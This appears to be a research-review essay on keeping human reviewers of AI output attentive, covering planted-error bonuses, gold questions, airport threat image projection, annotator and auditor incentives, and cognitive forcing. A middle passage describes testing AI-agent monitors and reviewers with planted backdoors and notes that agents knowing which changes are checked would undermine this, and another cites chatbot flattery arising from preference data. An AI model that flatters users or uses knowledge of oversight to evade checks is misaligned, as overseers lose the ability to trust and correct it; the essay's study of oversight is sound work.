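The proof also doesn't cover a bounty for each real error found, because the bounty depends on who corrected the output as well as on whether the output is right. At a 1 per cent error rate, a bounty of 50 produces an effort of 0.5 and costs the company an average of 0.25 per item. The company only has to examine the outputs that reviewers flag. But if the error rate falls to 0.1 per cent, the bounty must rise to 500 to produce the same effort, and a reviewer will be paid only about once every 2,000 items. The company also won't learn how many errors the reviewer missed.

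Some companies may stop paying for care. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) assume that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. For example, suppose a worker needs 10 to make up for the effort of careful work, which always succeeds, and 4 for passable work, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A firm must pay 15 for each success to make careful work worthwhile for the worker. If AI cuts those amounts to 9 and 1, the firm must pay 20, even though both kinds of work have become easier.

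Now suppose each success is worth 30 to the firm and workers have no better offer. Before AI, the firm makes 15 from careful work and 14 from passable work, so it pays for care. With AI, it makes 10 from careful work and 17 from passable work, so it stops paying for care. Careful work would still create more total value (21 compared with 17), but too much of it would go to the worker. The equivalent in review work would be a company that knowingly accepts perfunctory review.

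### Paying for errors the company planted

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant errors. The company replaces the AI's output with a wrong one on a random fraction r of items, and pays a bonus b for each planted error that the reviewer corrects. Reviewers know r and b but can't tell which items are planted. In the simple case, they choose an effort of:

e = rb

This formula does not include the AI's own error rate. If the company plants errors in 5 per cent of items and pays 10 for each one caught, effort is 0.5. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.25 per item, on top of any base wage. Since reviewers decide how hard to look before they know whether an item contains a planted error, they also catch half of the AI's real errors.

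The company could plant errors in only 1 per cent of items and pay 50 for each one caught. This would cost the same on average and waste less time on items whose answers the company already knows. But reviewers who dislike risk value a rare large bonus less than frequent small ones, so they would put in less effort.

Planted errors keep the cost per item steady, but the cost of catching each real error still rises as the AI improves. Under the 5 per cent scheme, the company pays about 53 in bonuses for each real error caught when the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and about 526 when it is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. Whether this is worth paying depends on how much harm an error would do.

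The model also assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output, so it leaves out false alarms. This is reasonable when the reviewer has to supply the right answer, but not when the only choice is to approve or reject. A reviewer who rejected every command would catch every planted error and earn 0.5 per item for no effort, while one who checked properly would earn 0.125 after subtracting effort. A company that pays approvers for catching errors should therefore make them say what is wrong, or withhold the bonus from those who reject too many correct outputs.

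Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulations. In one, based on survey data, it cut the budget needed for an equally precise estimate by about 80 per cent. But the simulated workers chose their effort according to the model, so the results can't show how real people would behave. The scheme still beat the alternatives in one variation where the workers responded to the bonus only 25 to 75 per cent as strongly as the company expected.

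### What if reviewers already want to check?

Reviewers in the model care only about money and effort. It is easy to add motivation as an illustration, though this is not one of Yin and colleagues' results. Suppose a reviewer's own willingness to check, m, adds directly to effort, so that with ordinary accuracy pay:

e = Rp + m

If R is 3 and m is 0.2, effort is 0.5 when the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and willingness accounts for 40 per cent of that effort. When the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, effort falls to 0.23 and willingness accounts for 87 per cent. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, willingness accounts for nearly all the effort. A company that pays for accuracy will therefore rely increasingly on its reviewers' willingness as its AI improves, perhaps without noticing.

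Reviewers might resent planted errors so much that the scheme destroys all of this willingness. The scheme would then help only if rb were greater than 0.2, which means a bonus of more than 4 when errors are planted in 5 per cent of items. A bonus of 10 would raise effort from 0.23 to 0.53, but a bonus of 2 would lower it to 0.13. If the company later dropped the scheme and the willingness didn't return, effort would be only 0.03.

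Such a complete loss is an extreme case, because the evidence for crowding out is mixed. Planted errors might increase willingness if reviewers value the feedback. The numbers mainly show that a weak scheme is the riskiest, because it can annoy reviewers without giving them much reason to check.

In its summary, Wharton advises managers that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That may be true, but a model that leaves out norms can't establish it. In the illustration, norms are almost the only thing sustaining attention once errors are rare.

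### Gold questions in data labelling

Companies that hire people to label data often mix in items with known answers, called gold questions, and use the results to screen workers or decide their bonuses. Yin and colleagues' proof implies that many of these questions will fail to reward checking if the worker sees an AI's suggested answer first, because a worker who accepts every suggestion will pass any gold question that the AI got right. A gold question rewards checking only if the suggested answer is wrong. If workers secretly use an AI tool that the company doesn't control, the company has to find questions that such tools get wrong.

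Annotators who compare two AI answers usually have no suggestion to copy, but people can reasonably disagree about which answer is better. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold questions for this work need nearly certain answers and should look like the ordinary questions. They picked the pairs that a reward model was most confident about. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model agreed with the human choice on more than 90 per cent of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about.

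They then tried these disguised questions on 90 annotators and compared them with obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. For each type, they compared the accuracy of annotators who passed every check with that of annotators who failed at least one, using the remaining questions. The gap was larger for the disguised questions. Disguised questions therefore seem better at identifying careless annotators, but the comparison doesn't show that they made anyone more careful.

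Pairs with a near-certain answer are also likely to be easy. An annotator who skims could judge all of them correctly and still prefer a fluent response with a false date in it, the kind of mistake that does the most harm in training.

Annotators can also adapt to a test. As the test becomes more precise, they can safely reduce their effort to just above what they need to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that the company's loss from being unable to observe effort therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 would cut the loss by a factor of about 2.4. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, partly because annotators can game a small set more easily.

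### Fake guns in real luggage

Airports have far more experience with planted errors than AI companies do. Many use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener finds out straight away whether they caught it. The projected threats also make targets more common, which should reduce misses.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at a European airport caught 88 per cent of projected threats. Earlier studies found rates of about 80 and 90 per cent. People can evidently keep finding planted targets in their daily work, though these figures don't show whether the same screeners would do worse without projection.

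They also don't show how many real threats the screeners would catch, because some of the projected images look fake. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's projected images. After adjusting for the extra missed images in the sample, 24 per cent had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Screeners also often complained about unrealistic scenarios, saying for example that no terrorist would hide a gun on top of a small purse. In all, 34 per cent of the images had a flaw or an unrealistic scenario. The share was 65 per cent when the threat appeared among loose items in a tray and 8 per cent when it appeared in a bag.

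The screeners knew that every image they rated contained a fake, so they may have noticed flaws they would miss at work. Even so, they rated only 14 per cent of the images as artificial overall. But the researchers warn that screeners could start to look for the flaws instead of weapons.

Managers can also run a planted-error programme for years without learning much from it. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses projected threats to monitor its officers and keep them attentive and skilled. Officers who score below a secret target in any month must take remedial training. But GAO found that some airports had not reported their results between 2009 and 2014, and TSA officials said they did not systematically analyse test results for national trends. GAO attributed the missing data to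 incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading.

Projected threats also test only screeners' work at the screen. In response to government inspectors' covert tests of its checkpoints in 2015, the TSA gave almost all its screeners an extra eight-hour course that included pat-downs and the limits of the equipment. Similarly, a bug planted in code would test whether a programmer reads the code, but not whether they read the commands that the agent runs.

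### When reviewers can spot the fakes

If reviewers can easily recognise planted errors, they may catch most of them while missing nearly all the real ones. In Yin and colleagues' model, reviewers put less effort into an item when they think it is less likely to be planted. Suppose a company plants errors in 5 per cent of items and pays a bonus of 10 for catching one, and reviewers can spot four-fifths of the planted errors at a glance. Only about 1 per cent of the remaining items are planted, so effort on those falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. The manager sees that reviewers catch about 82 per cent of planted errors, but they catch only about 10 per cent of real ones.

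If a reviewer can tell that an error is planted only by checking the output thoroughly, recognising it does no harm, because the reviewer has already done the work. Yin and colleagues give the example of proofreading, where finding a mistake takes much longer than correcting it. A planted error can be easier to fix than a natural one as long as it is just as hard to find.

They suggest two sources of planted errors. A company can alter correct outputs, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce mistakes the AI would never make. If the output is a number, a small change may fall within the range a careful reviewer would accept, and a large one may be obvious. The company can also reuse real mistakes that people caught in the past. These look natural, but there are fewer of them, and they may look dated once the company switches to a newer model. They also leave out any kind of mistake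 that every earlier reviewer missed, so a high score on them may overstate a reviewer's ability to catch errors.

### Feedback or surveillance?

Airports use the same projected threats to give screeners feedback and to decide who needs retraining. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that screeners would otherwise hear almost nothing about how well they detect threats, and argue that feedback supports motivation. But under EU rules, many airports suspend screeners with low scores until they have retrained and passed a test. Cognitive evaluation theory predicts that screeners who feel pressured by this will become less willing to do the work.

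Neither Yin and colleagues nor Riz à Porta and colleagues measured how planted errors affect motivation. A company could test this by randomly splitting its reviewers into two groups. It would tell all reviewers their own results privately, but send only one group's results to their managers too, then ask both groups how pressured they feel. To compare how well the groups check, it should use a separate set of known errors that look different from the planted ones.

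A company can't avoid resentment by keeping an incentive scheme secret, because a bonus nobody knows about can't affect effort. Secrecy makes more sense if the company only wants to measure the catch rate, since people who suspect a test tend to behave differently. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) think this probably makes such tests overstate how many real problems reviewers catch. In an incentive scheme, that suspicion is useful, provided reviewers are equally suspicious of every item.

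### Planting errors inside AI companies

Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research want AI companies to plant flaws, such as a hidden backdoor in a code change, in the work of their own AI agents and report how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They also suggest giving senior staff flawed proposals from AI agents on major decisions, such as whether to release a model, and counting how many the staff reject. They note that US clinical laboratories already have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples.

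Apollo has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in this way. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. (The paid testers to whom Anthropic showed a dangerous command were standing in for ordinary users.)

A combined miss rate wouldn't be enough to tell whether the people or the monitors were at fault. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and after further automated filtering people read about 50. A flaw planted at random among all the agents' work might never reach a person. To measure how carefully reviewers check, the company would have to put flaws directly into their queue. Even then, if 5 per cent of the 50 weekly transcripts were planted, it would take eight weeks to collect 20 results.

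Planted flaws can also do damage if nobody removes them. A projected gun is only an image, and a labelling company can delete its gold questions from the data. But if a reviewer approves a planted backdoor, other programmers or agents may build on the code before anyone takes it out. A company can reduce this risk by testing reviewers on a separate copy of the code, or by keeping a list of planted flaws and automatically blocking any that a reviewer approves. The AI agents shouldn't have access to that list, or they would know which of their changes people were really checking.

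## What do annotation and audit jobs do to the will to check?

Even if a bonus for catching errors is well designed, reviewers may care just as much about whether the work will still exist next week and what happens to them when a careful check finds nothing.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes Katya (a pseudonym), who lost her work in content marketing to AI and then took a job training it. Her employer, Mercor, sells training data to AI developers. She had to install monitoring software on her computer. Managers called the developer only "the client" and never told her what the project was for. Katya liked the work, although self-determination theory predicts that such conditions will weaken motivation. She found the model interesting, the pay was good, and she said it felt like having a real job.

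The task itself may have made up for the conditions. Katya wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, then ideal answers, then detailed criteria for judging an answer, so she was mostly making things rather than checking them. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and later cancelled it without warning. Her next job, rating conversations between a chatbot and its users, was closer to review. The introductory call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract. Because she had just lost one project, she worked until she had to sleep. Fear of losing the work, a controlled motive, kept her rating conversations when she was probably too tired to read them well.

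### What annotators report about the job

Other accounts describe similar insecurity. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and a campaign group on data workers in the United States, lists low wages, unpaid training, time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work. It also notes that workers value the flexibility. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes underpaid data workers in Kenya who have formed an association to fight for better conditions. Unions and campaigners are more likely to hear from unhappy workers, so these accounts can't show how common the problems are.

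Some annotators never really chose the job. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls taking up full-time work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk after a serious illness, with "no meaningful choice" about the low pay. (Chandler and Kapelner hired their image labellers on the same site, which Amazon decided to close on 30 September 2026.)

Annotators on the same project can also work on very different terms. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed 47 people who spent about a year creating conversations with an AI system that looks up documents. Seven worked for the same company as the researchers and earned an hourly wage. The other 40 received their instructions through an intermediary and earned money only for each conversation the company accepted. If it rejected one, they might have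 to redo it for nothing. Comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of pay, because the seven were also much older and generally more experienced.

Companies describe the work more favourably. The annotators behind *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human preferences between AI answers, worked for two contractors. One, Scale AI, openly lists the pay for each project and has specialists review pay disputes. The other, Translated, lets annotators appeal against bad ratings and disciplinary decisions. Being able to appeal could matter a good deal to annotators whose next job depends on their ratings.

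The table applies self-determination theory to these conditions.

| Condition | Need most at risk | Predicted effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only for accepted items | Autonomy | Annotators aim for whatever gets accepted |
| Time limits | Autonomy and competence | They stop before they know which answer is right |
| Unclear or changing guidelines | Competence | They can't tell whether they are doing well, so they stop trying to improve |
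| Secrecy about the purpose | Autonomy | They have no reason to accept the work as worthwhile |
| No contact with whoever set the task | Relatedness | They have no group whose standards they might adopt |
| Dismissal by score | Autonomy | They protect the score, even at the expense of accuracy |

The last two columns are predictions, and lack of time alone could explain some of the effects on checking. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content, and less from people who compare ordinary answers.

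### When agreement counts as accuracy

Companies that don't know which answer is better sometimes judge annotators by how often they agree with one another. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two well-known papers from 2022. Ouyang and colleagues used agreement to select annotators. Anthropic's researchers instead chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few whose work was very poor.

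A company that keeps annotators according to how often they agree with each other can end up dropping the one who checks. Suppose five annotators compare the same 100 pairs of answers. In 80 pairs the better answer is obvious. In the other 20, the longer answer looks better but contains a false date. One annotator looks up the dates and gets every pair right, while the other four skim and choose the longer answer all 20 times. The careful annotator agrees with each colleague on 80 per cent of pairs. Each skimmer agrees with the other three skimmers on every pair and with the careful annotator on 80 per cent, for an average of 95 per cent. If the company drops anyone whose average is below 85 per cent, it will lose the only person who looked up the dates, and the group's average agreement will rise to 100 per cent.

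The same score can identify careless annotators if their mistakes are unrelated. If the four skimmers still get 20 pairs wrong, but each of them at random, their average agreement falls to about 71 per cent while the careful annotator stays at 80. The problem arises when skimmers share a shortcut, because their matching mistakes raise their agreement. Gold questions avoid this because an annotator who answers correctly passes even when the others disagree.

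Hard items can also discourage careful reading. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 Americans recruited online each classified 20 texts, half of them easy and half difficult, and disagreed more on the difficult, ambiguous ones. An annotator who gets a difficult batch may therefore score badly however closely they read. If the company doesn't explain why, the annotator may conclude that they are bad at the job or that close reading isn't worth the effort.

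Employers have good reason to screen annotators somehow. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether "they" in a text meant one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers and blamed inattention. Since they had to pay everyone, the cost per 100 usable examples rose from about $41 to $93. Local students who tried out the task cost $69. They were right 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English, though with so few students the difference could be chance.

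### Handing the work to a chatbot

Annotators can also get a language model to do the work for them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates of how often this happens. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 34 per cent of participants on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, admitted using one to answer open-ended questions. The true figure may be higher, since some people won't admit it.

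Velutharambath and colleagues ran their own survey between August 2025 and March 2026. Of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. This figure counts researchers, not workers, so it doesn't show that the practice has spread since 2023. The share was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience, who may have run more studies or become better at spotting the signs. The most common signs were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work. Researchers who care about the problem can be tempted too, since nine of the 155 people who completed the survey said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it.

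All these figures concern written answers and cannot be applied to annotators who choose between two answers. A click has no writing style that could reveal chatbot use. These annotators may be just as tempted to use a chatbot, because reading two long answers takes much longer than pasting them into one.

The ratings might even improve when annotators outsource them to a chatbot. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that language models agreed with the original human coders about as well as people agreed with one another, while crowdworkers agreed with those coders less. But the company may believe it has an independent human check when it doesn't. If the chatbot and the model in training both accept the same false claim, nobody will catch it. Outsourcing also doesn't prove that an annotator has lost interest, since someone who earns a few cents an item may be enthusiastic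 about AI and still need to work faster.

### From careless ratings to a biased model

A shared shortcut harms a model more than random clicking does. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators compare answers carefully, and the rest either click at random or always pick the longer answer. The table shows the share of all ratings that would favour the shorter answer.

| Quality of the shorter answer | Careful annotators only | 30% click at random | 30% pick the longer answer |
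|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly better | 90% | 78% | 63% |
| Slightly better | 60% | 57% | 42% |
| Equally good | 50% | 50% | 35% |

Random clicking weakens the preference but never reverses it, so the company would need about twice as many ratings to be as sure which answer careful people prefer. If the careless annotators share a shortcut, the slightly worse answer wins, and more ratings from the same mix of people make the company more confident of the wrong result. A shared preference for confident answers would have the same effect.

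Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, as a hypothesis to test, that working conditions could produce shared bias of this kind. If thousands of annotators work under the same time limit, their judgement may shift in the same direction. The average rating would then be wrong even if each annotator rated independently, and measuring their agreement would not reveal the error.

Experiments support the later steps better than the first one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Gao and colleagues, who showed that training a language model to score highly on an imperfect reward model can make its true performance worse. The language model learns to score well even where the reward model is wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that image classifiers can exaggerate the links between gender and activities in their training data. Hall and colleagues later found that this exaggeration depends on model size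 and training time, so a model trained on biased ratings needn't always be more biased than the ratings.

There is also evidence of a shared bias in human preferences. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, which helps explain why chatbots flatter people. But an annotator can read two answers carefully and still prefer the flattering one. To connect the bias with motivation, researchers would have to randomly assign annotators to better or worse working conditions, train one model on each group's ratings, and compare the models.

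### Marked down for finding nothing

Financial auditors have more secure jobs, but careful checking can still count against them. An auditor who follows up a warning sign in a company's accounts will usually find an innocent explanation. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) asked supervisors to evaluate an auditor who had followed up such a sign. The auditor's reasoning and actions were always the same, and only the result varied. Supervisors showed an outcome effect, giving lower ratings when the investigation had not found a misstatement (an error in the accounts).

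Consulting a superior improved the auditor's ratings but did not remove the effect. According to a summary by IFAC, the international accountants' federation, the effect persisted even when the evaluators had approved the extra work themselves. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) found the effect again and were unable to reduce it. Auditors in the field expect to be judged this way, which gives them a reason to leave a doubtful figure alone.

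Marshall, Mullis and colleagues dispute that supervisors punish auditors for investigating. In two experiments with practising auditors, they separated the decision to investigate from its result and its cost. Again, auditors who found a misstatement got higher ratings than those who found nothing. But the researchers concluded that supervisors were rewarding auditors who found a misstatement rather than penalising those who didn't. They also found no penalty for going over budget.

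Auditors may have little incentive to investigate even when they aren't punished for finding nothing. Suppose a supervisor gives 5 points to an auditor who doesn't investigate, 5 to one who investigates and finds nothing, and 7 to one who finds a misstatement. If one investigation in a hundred finds a misstatement, investigating earns an average of only 0.02 points more than not investigating, and one awkward conversation with the client could outweigh that.

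Supervisors in other jobs also judge people by results that depend heavily on luck. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors’ Evaluations Overweight Subordinates’ Performance Outcomes?*, compared coaches' ratings of professional footballers after narrow wins and narrow losses. Coaches sharply lowered their ratings after a narrow loss, and player turnover tripled.

One remedy is to change how supervisors think. Brown and Millar (2023) tested this with auditors in *A matter of perspective*. According to Mitchael's *A Mile in Their Shoes*, evaluators who first wrote a few notes about the staff auditor's difficulties judged that auditor more fairly than the other evaluators did.

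### Do rewards for scepticism help?

Another remedy is to reward justified checks that find nothing. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested this in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* According to the working-paper version, the 110 auditors analysed in the main experiment had almost three years' experience on average. All read that they had earlier run extra tests on a client's depreciation figures. The tests had found no error, annoyed the client and gone over budget. Half then read that their manager had rated this work "exceeded expectations". The others got "met expectations", which auditors don't regard as a reward.

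Next, the auditors examined a sales figure that had risen by 9 per cent while measures such as the number of customers had fallen by 1, 21 or 41 per cent. Among the unrewarded auditors, 35 per cent wanted more work done when the fall was smallest and 70 per cent when it was largest. Among the rewarded auditors, the size of the fall made almost no difference, and only 44 per cent wanted more work done when it was largest. The rewarded auditors had noticed the mismatch, but only 53 per cent planned to mention it to their manager, compared with 79 per cent of the unrewarded auditors.

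The researchers think the rewarded auditors felt lucky and decided to stop while they were ahead. Consistent with this, those who thought the rating put them further ahead of their colleagues were less likely to ask for more work. But the evidence from this experiment is fairly weak. Each of the six groups had about 18 auditors, so the gap between 70 and 44 per cent could be due to chance, and rewarded and unrewarded auditors did not differ significantly overall.

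NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes two further experiments that strengthen the case. In one, 36 professional auditors again became less likely to act after a reward, while 52 accounting students became more likely to. Brazel and colleagues infer that auditors learn at work to see such a reward as a fluke, though students and auditors differ in other ways too. In the other, half of the 71 students read that their supervisor consistently supported checks of this kind. Those students became noticeably better at identifying and investigating warning signs.

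Auditors in the working paper also rated how motivated they had been to be sceptical, on a scale from 1 to 10. More motivated auditors were more likely to ask for further work, but the single reward did not raise motivation. Among unrewarded auditors, those most confident that their own managers would reward a fruitless check averaged 8.5, compared with 6.8 for the rest. Little other direct evidence from either job links motivation to checking. However, the auditors rated their motivation only after the task, so the ratings may reflect what they had just done.

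In a separate survey of 127 auditors, nearly all of whom had evaluated junior staff, respondents gave higher ratings to a justified check that turned up nothing if they expected their own superiors to approve. A manager who wants careful checking may therefore have to persuade the supervisors' own superiors first.

### Reviewing an AI that is usually right

People who review a reliable AI system are in a similar position to auditors. A quarter of the auditors in the main experiment said they had never found a material misstatement. A careful reviewer of AI output may also go months without finding anything serious, while the manager sees that this reviewer is slower than colleagues who approve everything.

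In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions* (Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues, 2020), practising auditors responded to warnings from data-analysis tools. Consistent rewards made the auditors more sceptical, but not when the tool often raised false alarms. The same might happen at a company whose automated monitor sends reviewers hundreds of harmless outputs for each bad one. But the auditors may have been sensible to ignore a poor tool, so the result doesn't show that they had lost the will to check.

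Auditors also seem to check less when they had no part in making the tool. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes an experiment by Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby in which 173 auditors saw a possible sign of fraud in the results of a data test. Of those who read that they had developed the test themselves, 54 per cent wanted to pursue the sign, compared with 26 per cent of those who read that they had inherited it. The researchers attribute the difference to a weaker sense of ownership, which resembles the loss of autonomy that self-determination theory would predict.

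A memo explaining how someone else had developed the test raised the figure from 26 to 34 per cent. The researchers conclude that such memos help, but if the groups were of equal size, the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance. Reviewers of AI output rarely develop the system they check, so the larger difference is more worrying for their employers.

AI reviewers differ from these auditors in several ways. The auditors in the experiments had a warning sign to justify the extra work, while someone reading an AI's output often has none, and so has even less to show for the time. On the other hand, a programmer who approves an agent's commands may have no supervisor rating each decision and no client who takes offence at being doubted, and is then more likely to stop reading out of boredom or trust than out of fear of a bad rating. Employers of AI reviewers can also plant errors, which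 audit firms mostly can't do, since they can hardly put false figures into a client's accounts. Planted errors let employers give credit for careful reading to someone who has found nothing wrong with the AI's own work all month.

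## Which task designs keep scrutiny real?

Credit for careful reading doesn't make it less dull, so an employer may also have to change the task. Faas and colleagues tried this with the eight tutors who reviewed students' conversations with an AI assistant on a statistics course. They followed the tutors for two months, redesigned the screen the tutors used, and then asked what had improved.

They judged the job by five criteria:

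- stimulating: the work calls for different skills and seems worth doing;
- mastery: reviewers understand the AI and their own role, and find out how well they are doing;
- autonomous: reviewers have a say in when and how they work;
- relational: the work connects them with colleagues and with the people it affects;
- tolerable: the workload is manageable and their responsibilities don't conflict.

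The initials spell SMART, a general model of good work developed by the organisational psychologists Sharon Parker and Caroline Knight. Mastery, autonomy and relations with others closely match the three needs in self-determination theory. The model also covers boredom and overwork, which can make a reviewer careless even if those needs are met.

Faas and a partly different team had adapted the model to oversight a year earlier, in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They held workshops with 12 people who had graded students in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Most began by regrading every answer and comparing the marks, which they found slow and frustrating. They preferred looking for cases where a person might make a difference, such as unusual answers and students just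 below the pass mark.

Two of the four groups then designed a screen with no accept button for individual answers, to avoid being drawn back into grading. This might suit an auditor, but an approver would have no way to let an output through.

Reviewers' sense of what is worthwhile can also skew which errors they look for. One participant searched for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group did. Another checked answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away. A team guided by these feelings would correct harsh grades and leave generous ones alone. The workshops produced opinions and paper sketches, but nobody counted how many wrong grades the participants found.

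### What changed for the tutors

The tutors called their review work "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore", mostly because the conversations were so alike. The exceptions were when they expected to make a difference, and one tutor described correcting the assistant's misbehaviour as "a dopamine hit". They had few complaints about autonomy and could manage the workload, though one said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

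In week nine the researchers made six changes:

- a filter let tutors pick conversations by features such as length;
- a button saved a conversation for later;
- an inbox gave tutors comments on their own feedback;
- a shared page let them show one another interesting conversations;
- a message box let them write to the anonymous student;
- the researchers rewrote the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' feedback, mainly so that it explained less and gave less away in its hints.

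Tutors valued the filter and the shared page most. Their ratings of mastery all rose except one, which stayed the same. But the tutors differed more than before on how stimulating the work was, so the changes may have helped only some of them. They spoke of a new "sense of community", yet all but one rated the task as equally or less relational than before. Faas and colleagues suspect that a little contact made tutors notice how much contact was missing.

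Even after the changes, tutors couldn't see whether their feedback mattered, which was the biggest problem. The assistant had changed only once, and at the end one tutor still asked whether anyone would take the reviews into account. Tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one noticed having treated a behaviour as a fault in one conversation and its opposite as a fault in another. A better screen can make such disagreements visible, but the course team still has to decide what counts as a mistake.

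Eight tutors used the new screen for about three weeks near the end of term, without a comparison group, and the researchers introduced all six changes at once. They didn't measure what share of faults the tutors caught, so the tutors may have found the work more rewarding without catching any more faults. Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, but Faas and colleagues see a risk in this, because a reviewer who learns the subject from an AI may become less able to tell when it is wrong.

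### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Laboratory experiments provide much better evidence about errors, but little about motivation. Many test cognitive forcing, which interrupts people's quick acceptance of a suggestion to make them think about it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the pictures.

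Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. These three kinds of forcing had similar effects, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
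| Found the right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people with no AI still did far better. Overall, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. The AI was right three times in four, and the figures imply that in those cases people with forcing found the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for those who saw its suggestion at once. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise notes that forcing reduces reliance on correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones. Forcing is therefore most useful where accepting a bad output does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

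People may dislike forcing designs less than the designs' reputation suggests. They rated them as more complex, but were only slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), a difference that could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. But catching an AI's mistakes is a good reason to think less of it, even for someone who doesn't mind being made to think.

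The researchers also measured need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped more people choose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement: the share rose from 2 to 11 per cent among people high in this trait and from 3 to 6 per cent among the others, though the second rise could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helps people high in the trait more. But on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, the two groups gained about equally (from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26). Forcing apparently got people low in the trait to look at the picture, even if it didn't get them to choose the best replacement.

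Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This was particularly true of people low in need for cognition, who tend not to enjoy thinking hard. If bored reviewers behave like these people, forcing will be least reliable where an employer needs it most. Bored reviewers may differ, though, because a stable dislike of thinking isn't the same as interest that has faded on the job.

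The choice of question also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing and the resulting draft. Asking what the plan assumed reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, though users thought it more helpful. Asking both questions worked no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have worked worse. If an employer lets reviewers vote on which questions to keep, they could therefore drop the most effective one.

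Deciding first is impractical when the output is long, since a programmer who wrote the whole program first wouldn't need the agent. But people can commit to something smaller. The research workflow in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) has people approve each choice of method before they can see the results it leads to, though nobody recorded how carefully they did so. Similarly, a programmer could note which files an agent ought to change before seeing which ones it changed. After fifty such notes, though, the programmer may enter anything just to continue.

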